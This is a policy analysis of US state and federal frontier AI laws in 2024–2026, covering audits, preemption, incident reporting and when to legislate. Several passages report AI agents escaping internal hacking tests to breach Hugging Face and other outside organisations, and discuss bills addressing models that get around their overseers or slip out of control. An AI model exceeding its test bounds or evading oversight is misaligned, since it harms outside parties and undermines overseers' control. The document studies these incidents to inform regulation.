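Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Neither version had taken effect by December 2026, more than two and a half years after the state passed what people called the country's first comprehensive AI law. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who led the original bill, also sponsored its replacement.

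Defenders of the 2024 act can reasonably reply that it never applied to anyone, so it never failed in practice. Its opponents relied on predictions, such as the fear that technology companies would avoid doing business in the state, which Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says many in the industry shared. The legislature was also under pressure from a lawsuit and from a federal government hostile to state AI laws. The repeal is therefore stronger evidence that the act had powerful enemies than that its duties were wrong. The long gap between signing and enforcement also worked as a safeguard, because legislators could rewrite the law before it did much damage.

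*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that a bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes. This is better evidence of a drafting fault, though Goodwin links the committee's creation to the same political pressures. The governor's doubts at signing are harder to attribute to those pressures, because they came before the lawsuit and the Trump administration. It seems fair to count the act as badly designed but not as a cause of lasting harm. Companies wasted some effort preparing for it, and people who faced biased decisions waited at least another 11 months for any protection under it, though nobody has measured either harm.

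Colorado's act is weaker evidence about frontier laws because it covered thousands of employers, landlords and insurers, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very large developers. A vague duty costs much more when thousands of companies each have to hire a lawyer to interpret it.

### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. According to Salib, this version covered developers spending at least $100 million on training and required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in 2026 they rewrote it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the general duty to prevent unreasonable risks and cut the maximum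 penalties by 90%.

Illinois also started from the California and New York laws, but it restored the audits that California had dropped. The House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Two months later, California enacted two laws about the auditors.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Independent audits | Penalties | Start date |
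|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | None required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same limits as New York | Publish safety practices; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Yearly for large developers from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
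| California's SB 813 | Auditors who want the state to recognise them as experts | Show competence and independence; report yearly | Voluntary for AI companies | Loss of recognition | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | Anyone selling or carrying out AI audits of the kind the law defines | Register; avoid conflicts of interest; sign each report | Sets rules for audits but does not require any | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Register due by 1 January 2029 |

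The states' deadlines are poorly coordinated. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, up to a year before California's register has to exist and two years before the date California's legislators once thought realistic. The CCIA, the trade group that opposed Connecticut's AI law, argues that no credible industry of independent AI auditors exists yet. The EU made a similar mistake when it fixed a start date for duties that depended on standards that had not yet been written. Still, few people will train as AI auditors before anyone has to hire one, so a firm deadline may be the quickest way to create the industry.

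The cost of audits could limit how independent the auditors are. After the Hugging Face break-in, the research organisation METR investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. The work used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, according to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided that access free, and a smaller group could not have paid for it itself. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

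Under the California statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a recognised auditor may charge the company it checks a market price, but the payment can't depend on the result. That rule stops the crudest kind of bribery, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. After Enron, Congress created a separate regulator for auditors of public companies. California gave the job of overseeing AI auditors to an existing state agency, although the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a January draft would have created a new AI commission.

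SB 813 gives companies only a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That seems about right for an untested method. A guaranteed defence would have rewarded companies for choosing the easiest auditor and forced courts to trust even bad audits.

### What the laws have produced so far

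California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the only frontier law that has been in force long enough to have results. Its most visible result is that the large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, have published safety frameworks. Most of them had already published something similar, partly because of promises they made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Much of this transparency therefore can't be credited to the law.

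The law did make those promises enforceable. A large developer now risks a penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was honest and reasonable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it. Before SB 53, only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake. But the rule also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a vague promise is harder to break. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

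Incident reports are harder to judge because they are confidential. The first official summary is due on 1 January 2027 and will give only anonymised totals. The first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day. California has not penalised anyone under SB 53, as far as public reports show, but the law's definitions may exclude much of what went wrong in 2026.

There are no good figures for compliance costs either. The costs are probably small for the largest companies, because a developer can meet its reporting duty with the system card (a document describing a model and its safety tests) that it would normally publish. The largest penalty, one million dollars, is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company subject to the main duties, so a large developer could treat it as a minor expense. Bad publicity is a bigger threat, at least for companies that market themselves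 as careful.

### Copied laws and real experiments

The common complaint that national companies have to obey many different state AI laws is only partly true for frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, but California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold and revenue limit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". Salib had argued in 2025 that states would find it much easier to copy one decent law than to write incompatible ones. Companies still have to deal with three sets of officials, and with audits in one state.

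Copying also spreads mistakes. If the compute threshold stops being a good indicator of danger, three legislatures will have to correct it, and once the first does, the states' rules will differ again until the others follow. The three laws resemble one law with two revised copies more than three separate attempts, so they are weak evidence that state legislatures in general write sensible AI rules. They should not count as three successes or three failures in a base rate estimate.

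Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein have also objected, in a passage Salib quotes, that one state's view of the right balance between risk and innovation may not represent the whole country's. This matters most for California, because a developer based there will rarely build a different model for other states. Salib answers that the early frontier bills let companies choose their own safety measures, so they imposed few of one state's preferences on the rest of the country. He also thought the average AI bill was so poor that a random one from Congress would probably be worse than what the states were offering. He thought Congress could override state laws later if they became a mess.

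The best argument for state lawmaking is that states can try different rules and learn from the results, but this is harder for frontier AI because a developer usually publishes one framework for all its customers. Comparing California with a state that has no such law would therefore reveal almost nothing about the law's effect. States can more easily learn about administration, such as whether an emergency office can understand technical reports. Illinois is about to test another administrative question, whether auditors find problems that a company had missed. Colorado's new law is better suited to comparison between states, because researchers can compare employers and landlords there with those in neighbouring states.

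So far the states have mainly learned what a governor will sign. California dropped its general duty of care after a veto, and New York dropped its own in negotiations with Hochul. Neither had any evidence about whether such a duty prevents accidents, because no state had tried one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later rules. That is a sound plan if the evidence reaches the people who write those rules, but the yearly report to California's legislature need only contain anonymised totals. A legislator in another state could learn from it how many incidents developers reported, but not which safeguard failed or whether a stricter law would have helped.

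## What Congress did before and after the AI incidents of 2026

California and New York wrote their frontier AI laws before any company had admitted that its AI agents had broken into another organisation. Congress still had not passed such a law when OpenAI admitted this in July 2026. Pessimists often predict both that a legislature does nothing until something frightens it and that it then legislates in haste. Congress's record can be used to test both predictions.

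### A year of arguing about the states

Before the incidents, Congress argued more about whether to let states regulate frontier AI than about how to regulate it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That November, House Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill, which members treat as must-pass, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed.

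President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

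The Senate rejected a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI and offered nothing in exchange, but this was not a vote for federal rules. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who forced the vote, did not object to preemption itself. A framework from her office would require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and would override state laws on that subject.

Members of Congress had plenty of warning about the technology. At a House roundtable in April 2026, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The Democrat Maxwell Frost said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place. On 4 June, less than seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Its chairman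 described models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

In an Annenberg survey earlier in the year, 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans already said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

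### The Great American AI Act

On the day of the cybersecurity hearing, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. The first part was a frontier AI law modelled on those of California, New York and Illinois, and other parts dealt with fraud, research and jobs.

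The main duties would have fallen on companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft defined this as a foreseeable risk that a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from the model helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Roll Call reports that the plan also had to cover models a company used only internally, including the risk that a model would get around its overseers, so the sponsors had considered this danger before the public heard of an example.

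Companies would have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Licensed outside auditors would have checked each company every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, or about $30 million for a violation lasting a month, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law.

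The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would have run the scheme. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts the center's planned budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million. That increase was one of the draft's best features, because it would have paid for people who can understand the disclosures.

In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws on subjects like privacy and civil rights would have stayed in force. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, meaning that it would replace them with similar federal duties that state attorneys general could help enforce. The draft would also have ended California's requirement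 that developers publish summaries of their training data, without creating a federal equivalent.

The line between development and use is hard to draw. If a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide methods with children, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports.

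Preemption of state rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office presented this as a way to force Congress to keep paying attention. Broadband Breakfast reports that the transparency and audit duties would have expired on the same date. If Congress had then deadlocked, the federal safety rules would have lapsed along with preemption, though states could have resumed regulating.

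Trade groups for the software and technology industries supported the draft. Labor unions and safety groups opposed it, mainly because of preemption. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to both Hendrix and Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. By the summer, then, Congress had a detailed draft that lacked majority support.

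### From the first disclosure to the elections

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. Anthropic later admitted that its models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. In each case the agents reached systems that were meant to be outside the test, and the public relied largely on the companies' accounts of what had happened.

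Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the sponsors must have written most of it before they knew about OpenAI's part in the attack. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, and the file name of Trahan's official summary carries the date 21 July. The sponsors did use the news to promote the bill. In a press release from Trahan's office, the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin called the escape exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

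The same day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system.

The legislative process then slowed the bills down. The sponsors had split up the June draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but that none of those had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, and called the process "frustratingly slow".

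Alarm about AI rose again in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade and the heads of several leading companies said development should slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House had one working week left before the elections. Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards, but the House did not return until after the elections.

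Senators were discussing a stronger measure than the House bill, a "duty of care" that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) adds that the government might be able to block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. California and New York had both dropped a general duty of this kind, so the incidents may have made senators more willing to consider it. But the old problem of defining "reasonable" precautions remained, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count.

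Trump said existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested that he would not sign such a bill. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

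### Voters and money

AI companies and their investors began preparing for the elections well before the incidents. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single national framework in place of differing state laws, and it chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These amounts are early pledges and donations, not either side's total spending by November.

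The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most voters cited AI and data centers in the exit poll, but it combined the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many of them were thinking about frontier AI. Crowell & Moring reports that voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. This suggests that electricity bills and local construction mattered a lot.

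Some prominent supporters of AI rules still won their races. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier bills, won a seat in the House. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had helped to defeat, beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. But we can't tell from two well-known winners what the money achieved. Researchers would have to compare similar races with and without it.

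### The weeks after the elections

Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The main change was to narrow its preemption of state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. By the end of the month Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

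Two Democrats and a Republican published a rival outline the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety plans, incident reports, penalties and emergency powers, again as a minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors had not finished the text and were still asking experts for comments. There were also bills to ban superintelligence, to require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review models before release, and to have a federal standards agency write guidance on controlling AI agents.

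House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and report to colleagues. The caucus is informal and cannot compel testimony. Incoming committee leaders who wanted to protect their own jurisdictions resisted the idea of a select committee on AI. On 1 December a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing on how AI "Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). One hearing on AI's benefits doesn't prove indifference to its dangers, especially since Republicans were about to lose control of the committee.

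At the start of December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. Lieu still hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended in early January.

New limits on chip exports had better prospects. A scandal over Nvidia and China broke at the end of October, and within weeks the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Members already had several draft bills to borrow from, and the defense bill had to pass by the end of the year. As with the American cities that tested new letters, an existing routine seems to have made action easier. There were also draft bills on frontier safety, but no must-pass bill to attach them to.

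### Whether the bills fit the incidents

The Hugging Face breach suggests judging a bill partly by whether it covers unreleased models, requires companies to report escapes that hurt nobody, and lets officials stop a dangerous test. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on the first two, though its sponsors had written most of it before the breach. The table compares the June draft with the July bill, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) for the July text.

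| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; more duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Audits every six months | Yearly audit; continuous assessment for the largest companies |
| Models used internally | Company must plan for the risks | Company must also report catastrophic risks to the government |
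| Stopping a model | Penalties and court injunctions | The commerce secretary can suspend development, release or internal use |
| State laws | Three-year freeze on laws about development | No new state duties in three areas; the summary lists no expiry date |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* |

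The July bill lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident. California's law limits that category to cases where someone dies or is injured, but Trahan's summary of the bill includes no such limit. The breach would therefore probably have been reportable under the bill, depending on how the full text defines "loss of control."

The emergency power fits the breach less well. The commerce secretary would need to find an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. After the Hugging Face breach, officials would have had to argue that a much larger attack was imminent. If they could make that case, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, for a total of up to 135 days before the secretary must make a new finding.

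Adding a spending test makes it harder for a company to avoid the heavier duties by releasing an efficient model, but the revenue test, like California's, still exempts a well-funded laboratory with no sales. Officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary includes no power to lower them. This is a weakness because, as algorithms improve, officials are more likely to need a lower compute threshold than a higher one.

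The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Excluding tests is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and a federal report each time they succeed would be unnecessary. But the exclusion should have ended once an agent left the test. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran may have already had the text ready when the news came.

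The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, has a related problem. It would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine a model before its release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This review could catch a model that helps people make weapons, but OpenAI's agents did their damage before release, while the company was still running its own tests.

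Between the July bill and the November outline, Trahan could respond to the full accounts of what had gone wrong. Broader incident reporting is a plausible response to those accounts, but the switch to a federal floor is not, because nothing in the breach showed whether states or Congress should make the rules. State lawmakers and safety groups had been asking for a federal floor since June, and the switch came after an election that strengthened their allies. It may still be a good change, since it keeps Congress from blocking a better state law.

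### Executive action in place of a statute

In June 2026, about a month before the Hugging Face disclosure, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It did so without a new law, using export-control powers, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals.

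Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who usually oppose heavy AI regulation, criticized the decision. In a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they called such uses of the power arbitrary and unexplained, and predicted that companies would hold back new models. The executive can act faster than Congress, which matters if a model is about to do harm. But unless the executive publishes its reasons, outsiders can't tell a necessary intervention from a mistaken or vindictive one, and the Trump administration was already in conflict with Anthropic.

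The FRONTIER Act addresses this episode more directly than the Hugging Face breach. The secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule may be easy to avoid, since an official could cite foreign espionage instead.

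The administration otherwise preferred voluntary measures. On 2 June, Trump ordered agencies to create a framework under which developers could let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Nobody can enforce it in court. It could still be useful if companies publish what their auditors find, but a company that fell behind a rival could abandon it without penalty.

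These measures also change the baseline for a later statute. If the accord leads companies to hire serious auditors, a law requiring audits will add less. If companies ignore it, the accord may still give members of Congress an excuse to wait.

### How fast Congress moved compared with earlier shocks

The first prediction, that Congress would do nothing before a shock, was half right. Members held hearings and wrote a long, fairly careful bill before July, but they passed nothing. The prediction that Congress would act hastily after a shock has failed so far. During the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, the House passed its version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 143 days after Enron went bankrupt. The same interval after OpenAI's disclosure ends on 11 December 2026, and at the start of that month the main House bill was still being rewritten.

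Elections were approaching in both cases, but in 2026 the House left Washington and the president opposed new rules. His opposition will matter as much after January as before. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A bill that needs this much Republican support is unlikely to be hasty, though it may be weak.

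Congress's slow pace also had some value. The July bill improved on the June draft in several ways, and Congress can still fix the testing exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act because the Act has not become law. But the delay left companies free to decide how much to disclose while they kept testing the same kinds of agents.

This is one legislature's response to one series of incidents, and the details could easily have been different. The breaches killed no one, they came just before a recess, and the president was hostile to regulation. An attack that shut down hospitals might have produced a law within weeks. The effect of the incidents is also impossible to separate from that of the researcher's resignation, the companies' calls for a slowdown and voters' anger about data centers. If a worse accident happens in 2027, members will probably use an existing bill, so the definitions in these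 drafts matter even if none passes this year.

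## When to legislate and how to keep a law correctable

Congress waited in 2026, which produced better drafts but left companies to set their own rules in the meantime. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a ban on leaded petrol in 1923 would have inconvenienced a few producers, but fifty years later carmakers had designed engines around the fuel and refiners needed years to switch.

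Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. This applies to laws as well as technologies, because legislators know least about how a law works when it is new. That is also when they can rewrite it most easily, since nobody has built a business around it yet.

People who accept the dilemma still disagree about what a legislature should do while it is ignorant. It could wait, require companies to disclose what they know, build the government's own expertise, or impose binding duties anyway.

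### Waiting until the problem takes shape

Dean Ball, who opposed California's first frontier bill and supported its second, argued for waiting in his September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 percent or more, but worried that legislators would be writing rules for a technology whose basic design nobody has settled.

His example is a model that can learn new skills on the job, as a person does. Developers might achieve this by letting the model take in far more text at once, and governing it would be much like governing today's models. Or they might build a model that keeps changing its own parameters as people use it. In that case, regulators would learn little from a safety test before release about the model customers have six months later.

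Ball is also unsure whether models that anyone can download are the best protection against a few enormously powerful companies or a terrible idea. A law passed now could settle the question by accident. As Wiblin summarises it, early rules could address the wrong problem with the wrong tools, through institutions that AI interests have captured.

Ball makes an exception for dangers that people already understand. Mathematicians are almost certain that a large enough quantum computer could break today's encryption, so governments and companies have begun replacing it before such a machine exists. Ball would strengthen defences against biological and cyber attacks now for similar reasons. He wants more confidence for broader rules, because he thinks being 60 or 70 percent sure of a forecast may justify a financial bet but not a policy that affects everyone.

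Wiblin objected that a government that waits for clarity may not have its rules and institutions ready in time, and that AI may never stop changing for long enough to become clear. An early law would also let officials learn from running it. Ball noted that no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented, so California had not lost much. This is weak support for waiting. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent, waiting a year would look harmless 99 times out of 100, whether or not it was wise.

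By June 2026 Ball had gone further, proposing in an essay that government-certified auditors check each AI company against its own published safety framework, according to SmarterX. He has also joined OpenAI to build its frontier AI policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports, so he now has a professional stake in these questions.

### Requiring disclosure first

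Supporters of disclosure laws want lawmakers to learn faster by making companies supply the evidence needed for stricter rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, cites the early internet as a warning, because technical decisions made then persisted even as risks emerged. It recommends using the early period of AI to gather evidence and write flexible rules. It also counts simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, so a legislature need not wait for harm to occur before acting.

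A duty to disclose also changes what companies write down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes ordinary legal advice against describing product dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may find the emails. Without a legal duty to document risks, companies that document them anyway create evidence against themselves that careless companies avoid.

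Disclosure alone cannot make AI companies behave well. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024) conceded that companies could respond to a transparency law by declaring very weak safety practices. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that disclosures give only the appearance of oversight unless the legislature pays for people who can evaluate them.

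### Building expertise and regulating little

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should spend heavily on expertise and regulate lightly for now. They assume that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. They also reason that nobody knows what form the change will take, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that the agencies that could do it well take years to build.

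Governments should therefore start hiring AI experts, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and helping companies guard their models against theft. Strict rules can wait until the need is clear. The first step in the United States would be to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal mandate and more money. Britain's equivalent gets about ten times as much funding.

Winter and Bullock make the radical argument that a measure that costs only public money is worth funding even if it has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, because so much depends on the other 5 percent. They are much less willing to support measures that slow innovation. They support reporting duties because these burden companies so little. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finalized, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months.

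They think governments are bad at predicting technology, and cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list for this reason. They think the federal government has already abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

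A bigger weakness is that the plan needs Congress to act twice, first to fund the experts now and then to pass strict rules quickly once the danger is clear. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Without legal authority, expert staff can warn a company but can't stop it. The plan would be safer if the first law included some binding powers that take effect only under stated conditions, an option they mention.

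### Anthropic's move to binding duties

In an October 2024 article, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay could produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing much harm. Models were improving fast, with the best result on one set of real programming problems rising from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. Anthropic asked for published safety policies, a way to verify them, incentives to improve them, and rules simple and flexible enough to change.

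The eighteen months ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities. California and New York had passed transparency laws by then, but Congress had not.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained why Anthropic had asked for so little until then. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless requirements and missed the main risks. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. A company that fixes a list of requirements in advance may well spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on ones that hardly matter. Rewriting a law is much harder than rewriting a company's policy.

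Because of Mythos, Amodei concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. He now wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

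Under the proposal in Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. The developer would also need to have earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which faces lighter requirements under California's law. Lawmakers could start with a less strict version of the rules and tighten it as models and testing methods improved.

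Some critics think the company is protecting itself. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a polemical newsletter article, accuses Anthropic of selling regulatory capture as "bipartisan wisdom". Its evidence is a New York Times article in which Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, asked Congress to mandate independent audits. The economic worry is reasonable. Suppose an evaluation costs $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04 percent for one earning $50 billion. Even with small firms exempt, an audit requirement would most burden companies just above the limit, which could become serious rivals.

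In Anthropic's defence, the exemption covers nearly all start-ups, and the government could use the blocking power against Anthropic's own models. But the government had already used export-control powers against those models in June 2026, so Anthropic would also gain from a law with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public. The best check is to compare what the company advocates with the bills it drafts. Anthropic did poorly on this in October, when it circulated a draft that critics judged weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

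One objection to the design comes from Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), which criticises a related scheme in which independent organisations certify whole AI systems and recertify them after changes. It argues that this is an indirect and often inefficient remedy if the concern is that people will misuse particular capabilities. That is a fair point about misuse, but it is less persuasive for loss of control, since nobody misused the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

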